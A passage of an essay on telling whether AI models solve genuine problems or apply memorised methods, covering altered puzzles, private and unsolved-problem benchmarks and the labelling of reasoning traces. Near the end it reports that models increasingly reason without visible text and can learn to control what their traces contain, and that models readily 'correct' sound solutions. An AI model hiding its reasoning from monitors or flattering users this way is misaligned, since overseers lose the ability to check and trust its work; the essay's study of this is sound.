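Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, all on items that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised techniques or assumptions. These figures are rough because the samples are small, and most of the errors had other causes. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of wrong answers matched the answer to the original item. This count misses cases where a model applied the old method to the new numbers,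 such as answering 233 for the unordered sums of 12.

The researchers also showed models the original item and its solution before asking the changed version, so they knew the old method was available to the model. After seeing the old solution, large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors on changed-method variants, but they made almost as many new ones, and most models' scores rose by less than 5 points. Some answers would have changed with any new prompt. Still, a worked solution should help a solver that checks whether it applies, and it helped nearly every model on the same-method variants.

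### Making the question easier

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) dealt with the objection about difficulty by turning famous puzzles into trivial versions they call "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

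The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by 3. For example, for all the chameleons to become maroon, the numbers of purple and yellow must reach zero together, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, and none is a multiple of 3, so every colour is ruled out. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon.

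Malek and colleagues made 97 such pairs. The models, which included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did well on the puzzles and worse on the unpuzzles. For 64 of the unpuzzles, the team wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever they meet a rival. Every model did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles. So the models could often handle the easy logic, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle misled them.

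In the chameleon case, the models may have memorised the conclusion more than the procedure. Rechecking the differences shows that the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons now differ by 0, so the old argument no longer rules anything out. A model that answers "no" has probably skipped this check.

A model might also treat the change as a misprint. People often misquote famous puzzles, and a helpful reader may answer the question the writer seems to have meant. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) has an example that fits this explanation. In Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, the number of pairs grows by the same recurrence as the sums of 1s and 2s. The altered version makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model identified this new condition but dismissed the reading as "trivial", treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile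 and applied the usual growth.

The football version can't settle this, because it doesn't resemble a puzzle that someone might have misquoted. An evaluator could add a note that the numbers are correct as written. If the model still gave the old answer, a suspected misprint would be an unlikely explanation. But the note would also prompt the model to check, so the evaluator should test each item with and without it.

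These puzzle studies used models from 2025 or earlier. It may be much harder to catch the best current models applying a memorised procedure, since some of them rejected all of Yang and Wang's flawed mechanics problems. Malek and colleagues have published their unpuzzles, so a future model could be trained on them and learn to look for a twist in any famous puzzle. Changed-method variants therefore become less useful as they become familiar, so evaluators who rely on them have to keep writing new ones.

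## Can we set tasks that no model has met?

An evaluator can look for a task that the model has never met instead of changing a familiar question. This is easy if only the wording has to be new. An evaluator could ask today for the cost of ploughing 45 acres at $6.25 an acre, and no existing model could have trained on that question. But it would still be an exercise for any model that can multiply. Researchers have five main sources of new tasks, but the model may already have a method for tasks from any of them.

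| Source of the tasks | What it rules out | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written after training ended | Learning from this question or its published solution | An older question that works the same way |
| Questions kept private | Learning from public copies | The method, or the question itself if a developer has seen it |
| Questions generated for the test | Learning the exact wording | The template or textbook method behind the question |
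| New games and puzzles | Knowing the rules in advance | Similar games and puzzles |
| Questions nobody has answered | Learning a solution, if there really is none | The techniques that a solution needs |

### New questions with known answers

Questions written after a model's training ended are the easiest of these tasks to produce, but they rule out recall only if the developer reports the correct training cutoff and the evaluator turns off web search. They probably won't be new to the next model, because its training data will probably include them.

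An evaluator who generates questions automatically can replace them whenever they leak. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. The system first builds a chain of steps, each applying a definition or algorithm from the chapter, and then writes a question whose solution follows that chain. The researchers left out the textbooks' own exercises to avoid copying them. Experts checked a random sample and found errors in 3% of the machine-learning questions and none of the finance questions.

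Every question in this system starts from methods that a textbook explains, and models have probably trained on many such textbooks. The solver may still have to work out which methods to combine, as in Yeo's rhombus task, but the system aims to cover a subject evenly, not to find tasks without a ready method. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which designed the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6, which checked them, also took the test. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a model can set a question that it couldn't answer. Working forwards from a solution can be much easier than working back from a question, just as multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.

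Other researchers pay experts to write questions, then keep the questions private. The best-known set in mathematics is *FrontierMath*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models reached 94% on it by September 2026. He had predicted only 32% by the end of the year, although he was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters.

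OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath questions and, according to United Nations University's *Mathematicians Create New AI Math Test With Unpublished Problems*, has preferential access to them. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it didn't. Any private test of a commercial model has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company's computers.

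Even a question that has never leaked may need only a standard method. *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 57 questions that were not in any public collection. OpenAI's o3-mini solved about half of the advanced graduate questions, but models failed most of the research-level ones. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could get the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues), for under $3 each on average. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

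A typical calculation in *TheoPhysEval* would take a world expert about a day or less. Some calculations may be long but routine, like inverting Schoenfeld's 27 × 27 matrix. Chung and colleagues write that many new papers in theoretical physics combine steps from earlier work in fairly straightforward ways, and that the main difficulty is often remembering that work and seeing the connection. This is a problem for a researcher who has to find the connection, but not for one who has already made it in three earlier papers. A score of 49 out of 50 does not distinguish between these cases.

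### Three rounds of First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started a project called First Proof to test AI on questions from their own research. They chose ten results that they had needed for larger pieces of research and had already proved in about five pages or less. They had never posted the proofs online, so models could be allowed to search the internet. They published the questions with encrypted answers and released the key a week later. In the team's preliminary tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had one attempt at each question and failed many of them.

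The models did better in later rounds. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven of the ten questions in the second round, in June. In the third, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours without human help, and thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing their source. GPT-6 Astra solved seven questions. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra repeatedly and checks its work, solved nine. A system built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 solved none. Each of the ten questions was solved by at least one system.

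Each round uses different questions, so some of the improvement could come from easier ones. Ten questions is also a small sample, and ProofCouncil solved only two more than Astra. But ProofCouncil uses Astra, so both systems draw on the same training data. If the two extra solutions weren't luck, they came from more attempts and more checking, which Schoenfeld would have called monitoring.

First Proof protects unusually well against recall, but it can't rule out a familiar method, because researchers often need a small result that any specialist could prove by standard means. The referees also judged whether each proof properly credited existing work, and found that only four of Astra's ten did. In the other six, the references are a poor guide to how much of the argument was already known.

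The supply of such questions is limited because a mathematician may come up with only a few a year. The project publishes the questions, solutions and referee reports after each round, so later models can train on them. The organisers plan a fourth round for January 2027.

### Unfamiliar games and puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced a set of puzzles designed so that specialist knowledge would not help. The puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, use small grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule behind it and applies the rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape or to complete a symmetrical pattern. These ideas are familiar to children, but the solver has to work out which of them matters in each puzzle.

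ARC-AGI has public puzzles for practice and private ones for testing. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a private set in December 2024, after OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles, as the benchmark allows. o3 had therefore practised this type of task, even though it had never seen the particular rules in the test. Chollet and colleagues later moved to small games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. This removes more of what a model could know beforehand, although practice on many such games could teach it a routine for exploring a new one.

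### Questions nobody has answered

If nobody has solved a question, a model can't have learned the solution, but its answer may be hard to mark. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, mathematicians contributed unsolved questions whose answers a computer can check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but mathematicians had been looking for such a grid for decades.

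Contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each question, with estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. Their guesses of how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of solving a question ranged from a week to ten years. Many added that these guesses might be no better than noise.

At the launch, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known solutions. They showed little promise on the unsolved versions, and sometimes identified a question as open and stopped working on it. Comparing the two versions is close to comparing exercises with problems, except that the unsolved versions may simply be harder.

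According to Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 questions then in the set by August 2026, mostly less interesting ones. Epoch AI marked the Hadamard matrix question, among others, as solved by AI that month, but only provisionally, because the credit went to three people and Claude. In another case, one of the mathematicians said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI contributions clearly. Epoch AI first counted that solution as human, then in September introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where people direct an AI and the AI is essential. The label is sensible, but it makes Schoenfeld's question harder to ask, because if a person chooses the approach and a model carries it out, the task may have been a problem for the pair and an exercise for the model.

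A question can also have a solution that nobody involved has noticed. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some had been solved years earlier.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers. This was useful, and some of the papers would have been hard for a person to find, but GPT-5 had not worked out the proofs itself.

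Researchers checked more carefully after that. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which Google's Gemini went through 700 Erdős conjectures that the site listed as open. Experts examined its results and classified 13 conjectures as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed new, while the other eight conjectures already had solutions in the literature. A published answer can also be hard to recognise. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces one of them, number 397, to a selection test for China's 2012 olympiad team. A search for "Erdős problem 397" would not have found that test.

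Some questions really were unsolved but had attracted little attention. Bloom has said that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They may have stayed open because nobody competent had spent a few hours on them. A model can't recall an answer to such a question, but if it knows the technique, the question could still be close to an exercise.

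A question is "universal" in Davis's sense if nobody is known to have solved it, but this is weak evidence that it's a problem for a particular solver. The evidence is much stronger if many experts have tried the standard methods and failed, so Epoch AI's estimates of the number of serious attempts are valuable to a tester, even if they are rough.

### A counterexample in three dimensions

The Jacobian conjecture had received that kind of scrutiny. In three dimensions, it concerns formulas that turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian, a quantity calculated from the formulas, describes how they stretch space near each point. If it is never zero, the formulas can be undone near any point, meaning that two different starting points close together never give the same result. The conjecture was that they can then be undone everywhere.

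In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere. But the formulas send all three of the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no one can tell from the result alone which point it came from.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Checking the counterexample takes a brief calculation, but finding it by brute force looks highly unlikely. For the Jacobian to be constant, roughly 1,300 other terms have to cancel, far more than the coefficients a searcher could adjust.

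Mathematicians have since found a simpler way to see why the counterexample works. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is the product of x − 1 and x² − 5x + 6, but also of x − 2 and x² − 4x + 3, and of x − 3 and x² − 3x + 2, so the cubic alone doesn't tell you which pair of factors you started from. But if you already know the pair approximately, and its two factors have no root in common, you can tell which root belongs to the linear factor and recover the pair. You can therefore undo this kind of multiplication locally but not globally, which is the property a counterexample must have.

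The remaining step is to cut the construction down to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can show by calculation that one cut works, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

Recall is an unlikely explanation for this result. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) writes that he asked Claude a couple of days after the announcement whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. That may not have been the version of Claude that produced the result, but if a solution had been in the literature, specialists would almost certainly have pointed it out by now.

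The techniques, on the other hand, were familiar. Multiplying polynomials is school algebra, and the test for a common root is standard. But specialists knew these techniques and had not found the example, much as a student can know all about midpoints without realising that they will give the fourth corner of the rhombus. We therefore can't conclude that Claude only applied known techniques. The neat explanation also came after the discovery, so we can't tell from it how the model found the example.

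People also contributed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Somebody had to think a counterexample was worth looking for, which may be a large part of the work when the conjecture is famous.

### Known techniques and new proofs

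Only a minority of the recent AI results are counterexamples, which might be a special case because a solver can find one without building a general theory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among them (21%). djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

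One paper in the OpenAI release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The result is extraordinary, but Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Six weeks later, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, so all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

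The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes this "trick" as replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. The trick and both papers appeared in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

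Judging by Sauer's account, neither paper mentions the two problems as an application, and Sauer was stunned to see the trick used on them. A sceptic could still object that the model only used a method Sauer had supplied. But if using an old technique disqualified a solution, it would also disqualify Sauer's own work, because he too had reused the trick in unexpected contexts.

A better objection is that a model can know far more techniques than any person and try them much faster. If it simply tried them all until something worked, it would have a general method for many unsolved questions, and choosing what to try, the main difficulty for people, would matter less. This search is hopeless when a solution needs several techniques in the right combination, because there are soon too many combinations to try. It is more plausible for an obscure question that one neglected technique can settle.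 Epoch AI warned of a related case when it launched its set: an existing result, unknown to the people who had tried a question, might largely answer it.

In July 2026 Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* judged that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. Epoch AI wants to know whether a model can develop new theory to solve a problem. That is a higher standard than Schoenfeld's, since he did not require his students to develop new theory.

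### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems is little help in judging how often a model succeeds. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems on 1 August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company gave the cost of each success but not how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. In a lecture that year, Tao made the same complaint about AI mathematics in general. Without the number of failures, an evaluator can't tell a model that solves most of the problems it tries from one that solves one in a hundred.

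Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed the list in advance. Bloom chose the open Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

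In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One of these was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, at age 18. It is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of 2 have this property. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 16 selections, including the empty one, and their totals run from 0 to 15 without a repeat. But {3, 5, 6, 7} works too, and its largest number is smaller.

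Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. In the set of the first n powers of 2, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ, and the best construction before Astra's lowered it to about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this fraction can't fall below some fixed positive level. Astra proved that it can be as small as you like if n is large enough. The proof used linear algebra, which every mathematician knows, but the question had been open for 95 years.

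Different lists give very different success rates:

| Set of open problems | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---:|---|
| *FrontierMath Erdős*, September 2026 | 2 of 68 (3%) | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each, $300 limit |
| *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, August 2026 | 3 of 50 (6%) | Any AI system, no common budget |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | 372 of about 4,000 (9%) | One internal model, including partial solutions |
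| The 100 open problems that papers mention most | 32 of 100 (32%) | Resolved in the six months to December 2026, during the wave of AI results |

Leech and colleagues put the share of complete solutions in OpenAI's release at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. So the model completely solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. The most striking figure in the table is djbinder's count of 32, which exceeds the number resolved between 1992 and 2025. That count covers a list of famous problems, regardless of who worked on them or how much they spent, so it doesn't measure how often a given model succeeds.

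No list is a fair sample of unsolved mathematics. Epoch AI needs answers that a program can check, which favours concrete objects over general theories. Adamczewski and Bloom need conjectures they can state in Lean, and seven of their problems concern one of Bloom's favourite topics. Models' scores on these problems may also be too low, because a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget while translating it into Lean. Famous problems attract the most effort, while obscure ones are more likely to have an easy solution that everyone has missed.

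Epoch AI also removes each problem from its set once it is solved, because later systems could look up the answer. As a result, the set can't give a score for comparing models over time. Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out every conjecture that someone solved before the newest model's training ended, and comparing all the models on the rest. That comparison is fair, but the remaining conjectures will tend to be the hardest.

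Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra repeatedly on the same problems, which gives a little more information than a score does. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four. On a first reading, the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs. If Astra had been following one ready procedure, it would probably have produced the same argument each time. But it could also have had several suitable techniques available, and a count of solved problems can't show whether it did.

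## Can the way a model works show that it is solving a problem?

The finished proofs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the Erdős problems don't show how it found them. Schoenfeld had the same difficulty with students' answer sheets, so he recorded people thinking aloud as they worked. *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Schoenfeld, 1981) sets out a framework for analysing such recordings. The analyst divides an attempt into stretches called episodes, labels each one as reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing or verifying, and plots the labels on a timeline.

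### Twenty minutes on one calculation

In one recording, two students had to place three points on a circle so that the triangle joining them had the largest possible area, and justify their answer. They guessed correctly that the triangle should be equilateral, then worked on calculating its area until their twenty minutes ran out. Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, and they couldn't say.

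It wouldn't have helped much, because the area of one triangle doesn't show that every other triangle is smaller. A short argument shows that a triangle with unequal sides can't be the largest. If two sides are unequal, moving the corner where they meet to the middle of its arc increases the height without changing the opposite side, so the area increases.

Schoenfeld knew both students well and was sure they had learned enough mathematics to solve the problem. They had taken an exam with a similar problem a week or two earlier. So when evaluators find something similar to a test item in a model's training data, they should not assume that the model has a ready method for solving the item.

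Schoenfeld contrasts this pair with a mathematician working on a topic he hadn't studied for years. The mathematician had to use only a ruler and compass to draw a line parallel to the base of a triangle that cut its area in half, and then decide whether similar lines could cut the triangle into five equal parts. He spent more than half his time making sense of the task and regularly commented on how he was doing.

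He reduced the second part to constructing a length of √15. He noticed that 15 is 16 − 1, but said that this didn't seem the way to go, and tried to recall some algebra he had last taught five years before. Then he returned to 16 − 1 and solved the problem with a right-angled triangle that has a hypotenuse of 4 and one side of 1, so its third side is √15. According to Schoenfeld, he began with fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students who tried the problem, and nearly all of them failed.

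Another pair of students had taken Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, where he walked around the room asking groups what they were doing, why, and how it would help. The pair started from an unfounded assumption but noticed after about four minutes. Their second approach led to eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation before one of them said they weren't getting anywhere. They started again and soon found a solution.

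Beyond these three illustrative cases, Schoenfeld has figures for a larger group. In more than a hundred recordings of students working on unfamiliar problems, about 60% of attempts followed the first pair's pattern of choosing an approach quickly and never reconsidering it. After the course, the share was under 20%, and more attempts succeeded. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the monitoring and how much from a term of practice on problems.

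Schoenfeld adds that students rarely get stuck like this on routine exercises, because they can tell from the setting which technique to use. In a test on quadratic equations, for example, they know they will need the quadratic formula. But their timeline would look much like the first pair's, with a little reading followed by a long calculation, so the timeline alone can't distinguish a student who has a method from one who has grabbed the first idea that came to mind. Whether the calculation brings the student closer to a solution is better evidence.

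### Labelling a model's reasoning

The reasoning trace that a model writes before its answer looks like a transcript of someone thinking aloud. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Schoenfeld's labels to traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Human annotators labelled 38 traces containing 3,087 sentences, and used a seventh label, "monitor", for remarks such as "But wait, hold on."

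Some labels tended to follow others, with planning often leading to implementing and exploring to analysing. The researchers see a strong alignment with human behaviour, but they didn't compare the traces with human attempts labelled in the same way. In almost any written solution, the plan for a step comes before the step itself, so this pattern would be hard to avoid.

They also tested whether software could do the labelling. GPT-4.1 did best, matching the human labels on 80.5% of the sentences held back for testing. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.76, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and where 1 is perfect agreement. It labelled about 28% of the sentences as verifying, compared with 20% for the human labellers, mostly because it mistook analysis and calculation for checking. A study that relied on these labels would overestimate how much the model being studied checks its work.

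In December 2025 the same group published a much larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues), which collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled the sentences, and its labels matched human ones on 86% of a hand-labelled sample (kappa 0.83). The researchers later repeated the analysis with four of the models on 50 primary-school word problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of each model's text that went to four of the activities.

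| Model | Tasks | Analysing | Exploring | Implementing | Verifying |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Olympiad | 31 | 9 | 36 | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Olympiad | 27 | 13 | 34 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Olympiad | 26 | 12 | 37 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Olympiad | 13 | 1 | 66 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Primary school | 13 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Primary school | 6 | 4 | 16 | 56 |
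| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Primary school | 2 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B mostly carried out a solution. With it on, the model divided its text more evenly among different activities, and its traces often alternated between exploring and monitoring. Across the reasoning models, analysis was most common early in a trace, implementation in the middle and verification towards the end.

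Li, Fan and colleagues tested whether these patterns go with correct answers by fitting a statistical model to 500 traces from five open models. Traces in which exploring led to monitoring or to fresh analysis were more likely to end in a correct answer. Traces that contained a large share of exploring, or went straight from exploring to an answer, were less likely to. Similarly, Schoenfeld saw that students who had taken his course succeeded by stopping to assess their progress.

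However, the predictors didn't include how hard each problem was. Difficulty makes a model both explore more and fail more often, so some of these patterns may simply reflect difficulty. We might even expect a model to explore a lot when a task is a problem in Schoenfeld's sense, whether or not the model solves it.

The comparison with primary-school questions is the closest either study comes to comparing exercises with problems. Both reasoning models explored less on these questions, as Schoenfeld would expect. But the questions are shorter and easier as well as more familiar, so we can't attribute the difference to familiarity. On the same questions, checking made up more than half of Qwen3-32B's text but only 8% of DeepSeek-R1's. Heavy checking is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a method, because its developers may simply have trained it to check.

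### Insight and brute force

An evaluator can also examine what kind of solution a model found. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from a public puzzle website. They used OpenAI's o3 to classify whether each solution relied on brute force, meaning an exhaustive search through the possibilities, or on an insight that made the search unnecessary.

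In one puzzle, the solver has to find a six-digit number from several clues. A long clue describes six versions of the number and compares two digits of their total with the number's last two digits. The six versions are the number's six rotations, so each digit appears once in each place, and the total must be 111,111 times the sum of the digits. According to another clue, the sum of the digits equals the number formed by the last two digits. Together, the two clues imply that the last two digits add up to less than 10.

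The human solution on the website used this shortcut first, which left few candidates. o3 left the long clue until the end, then wrote out all six rotations of 416,723 and added them to get 2,555,553. The check succeeds either way, so a reader couldn't tell from the answer alone that o3 had missed the shortcut.

All the models sometimes used brute force where the human solution did not, though the stronger ones did so less often. The models also used it less when they were told to be mathematically rigorous or were given a hint. A model that uses brute force under one set of instructions may therefore be capable of a better method.

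Brute force and insight don't correspond to Schoenfeld's exercises and problems. Han and colleagues point out that people often fall back on brute force when they can't see how to solve something, so a long search may be a sign that the task is a problem for the solver. An elegant solution may be one the model has read, since these puzzles were online with their answers. Han and colleagues think contamination is limited because the models still failed many puzzles. That is weak evidence, because a model can fail items it has trained on, as Olmo 3 did with ZebraLogic.

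### The case for scoring the process

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should score a model's steps as well as its answers. It distinguishes three ways of getting a right answer. In memorisation, the model reproduces, almost word for word, text it has seen. In what the paper calls comprehension, the model relies on learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. For example, it might link "where the people were" with "populated areas" in a multiple-choice question. In reasoning, the model searches for the answer, and the result so far determines both its next step and when it stops.

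Their example of how practice changes a test closely resembles Schoenfeld's distinction. A model that has seen three questions like those in GSM8K may still have to reason to answer the fourth, but after 10,000 such questions it may need only what they call "muscle memory".

But Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning includes some of what Schoenfeld would call exercises. For example, the standard way to find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is to divide 48 by 18, which leaves 12, then 18 by 12, which leaves 6, then 12 by 6, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Each remainder determines the next division and whether to stop, so this counts as reasoning under their definition. For Schoenfeld, it would be an exercise for anyone who knows the method. Evidence that a model went through an adaptive series of steps therefore does not show that it had to work out which steps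 to take.

The argument for looking at written steps is partly mathematical. A language model does a fixed number of rounds of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces. If a task needs more rounds than that, the model can write down a partial result and continue from there. Much of the work on tasks that need many steps in sequence should therefore pass through the text.

Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check two properties of a trace. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another, which a program can often verify in arithmetic or formal proofs. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. An evaluator can test faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

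Both checks would expose a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. But a model that has learned Milne's method for pricing sheep could write out every step correctly, and its answer could depend on each step. Its trace would then be valid and faithful, yet the task would still be an exercise because the model already knew the method.

### When the text is a poor record of the work

A trace can also show the usual signs of careful work when the model has little ability. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. As the table shows, it divides its effort in a similar way to DeepSeek-R1 and spends slightly more of its text on exploring and verifying. But it solved only 17% of the mathematical brainteasers, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 67%.

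Han and colleagues found that models would also "correct" work that wasn't wrong. They took 14 difficult puzzles that o3 had failed and asked models to fix the correct human solution using o3's faulty one. The models usually accepted that the human solution was wrong and rarely defended it. An evaluator who counted admissions of error would have given the models credit for self-correction.

Other researchers have tested whether traces reflect the computation behind an answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which models often gave the same answer even after researchers shortened the reasoning, reworded it or inserted mistakes. Such a trace may be an explanation that the model would have written however it reached the answer. They also cite a reply to this criticism, that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions the hint. They conclude that researchers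 should measure faithfulness and try to improve it. This is reasonable, but it means nobody should treat a trace as evidence before testing it.

Developers also train models to produce shorter traces, because long ones are expensive, and this can change what the traces contain. One method in Li, Fan and colleagues' study cut the small model's average trace length by three quarters, and the share of text spent on verifying fell from 11% to 7%. The method in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) shortened traces but left the mix of activities almost unchanged. If an evaluator sees less checking in a new version of a model, the cause may only be a method used to shorten its traces.

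The best current models may be leaving less and less visible reasoning to analyse. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning traces contain. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra already does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, Schoenfeld's method is least useful for Astra, even though its solutions are the ones that most need explaining.

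Some developers also hide the traces. Li, Fan and colleagues could see only the final responses of o1-mini and o3-mini, in which exploring made up less than 1% of the text. These responses looked more like those of models that don't reason before answering. But a published proof normally leaves out its author's dead ends too, so a tidy solution doesn't show that the solver had a method from the start.

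Traces are therefore better evidence that a model lacked a ready method than that it had one. If a model abandons an approach for a good reason, finds another that works, and gives a different answer when an evaluator changes the steps in the trace, it probably had no ready method. A direct solution is harder to interpret, because the model may have recalled a method or worked one out without writing it down. Schoenfeld could interpret the first pair's twenty minutes of work partly because he knew what the two students had learned and what had been on their last exam, but few evaluators know that much about a model.

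## How would one build a test on this distinction?

Nobody seems to have built a benchmark around Schoenfeld's distinction, but researchers have tried most of the parts that such a test would need. A designer could combine them in this order:

1. State the ability that the test should measure, and which results would count for and against it.
2. Record what outsiders know about the model's training.
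3. Write items in matched sets, each with a published item, a same-method variant, a changed-method variant and a new task.
4. Have experts solve every item and name the method they used.
5. Search for duplicates of the items.
6. Fix the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts.
7. Keep some of the sets in reserve for later models.
8. Report a separate score for each kind of item.

### Stating the claim

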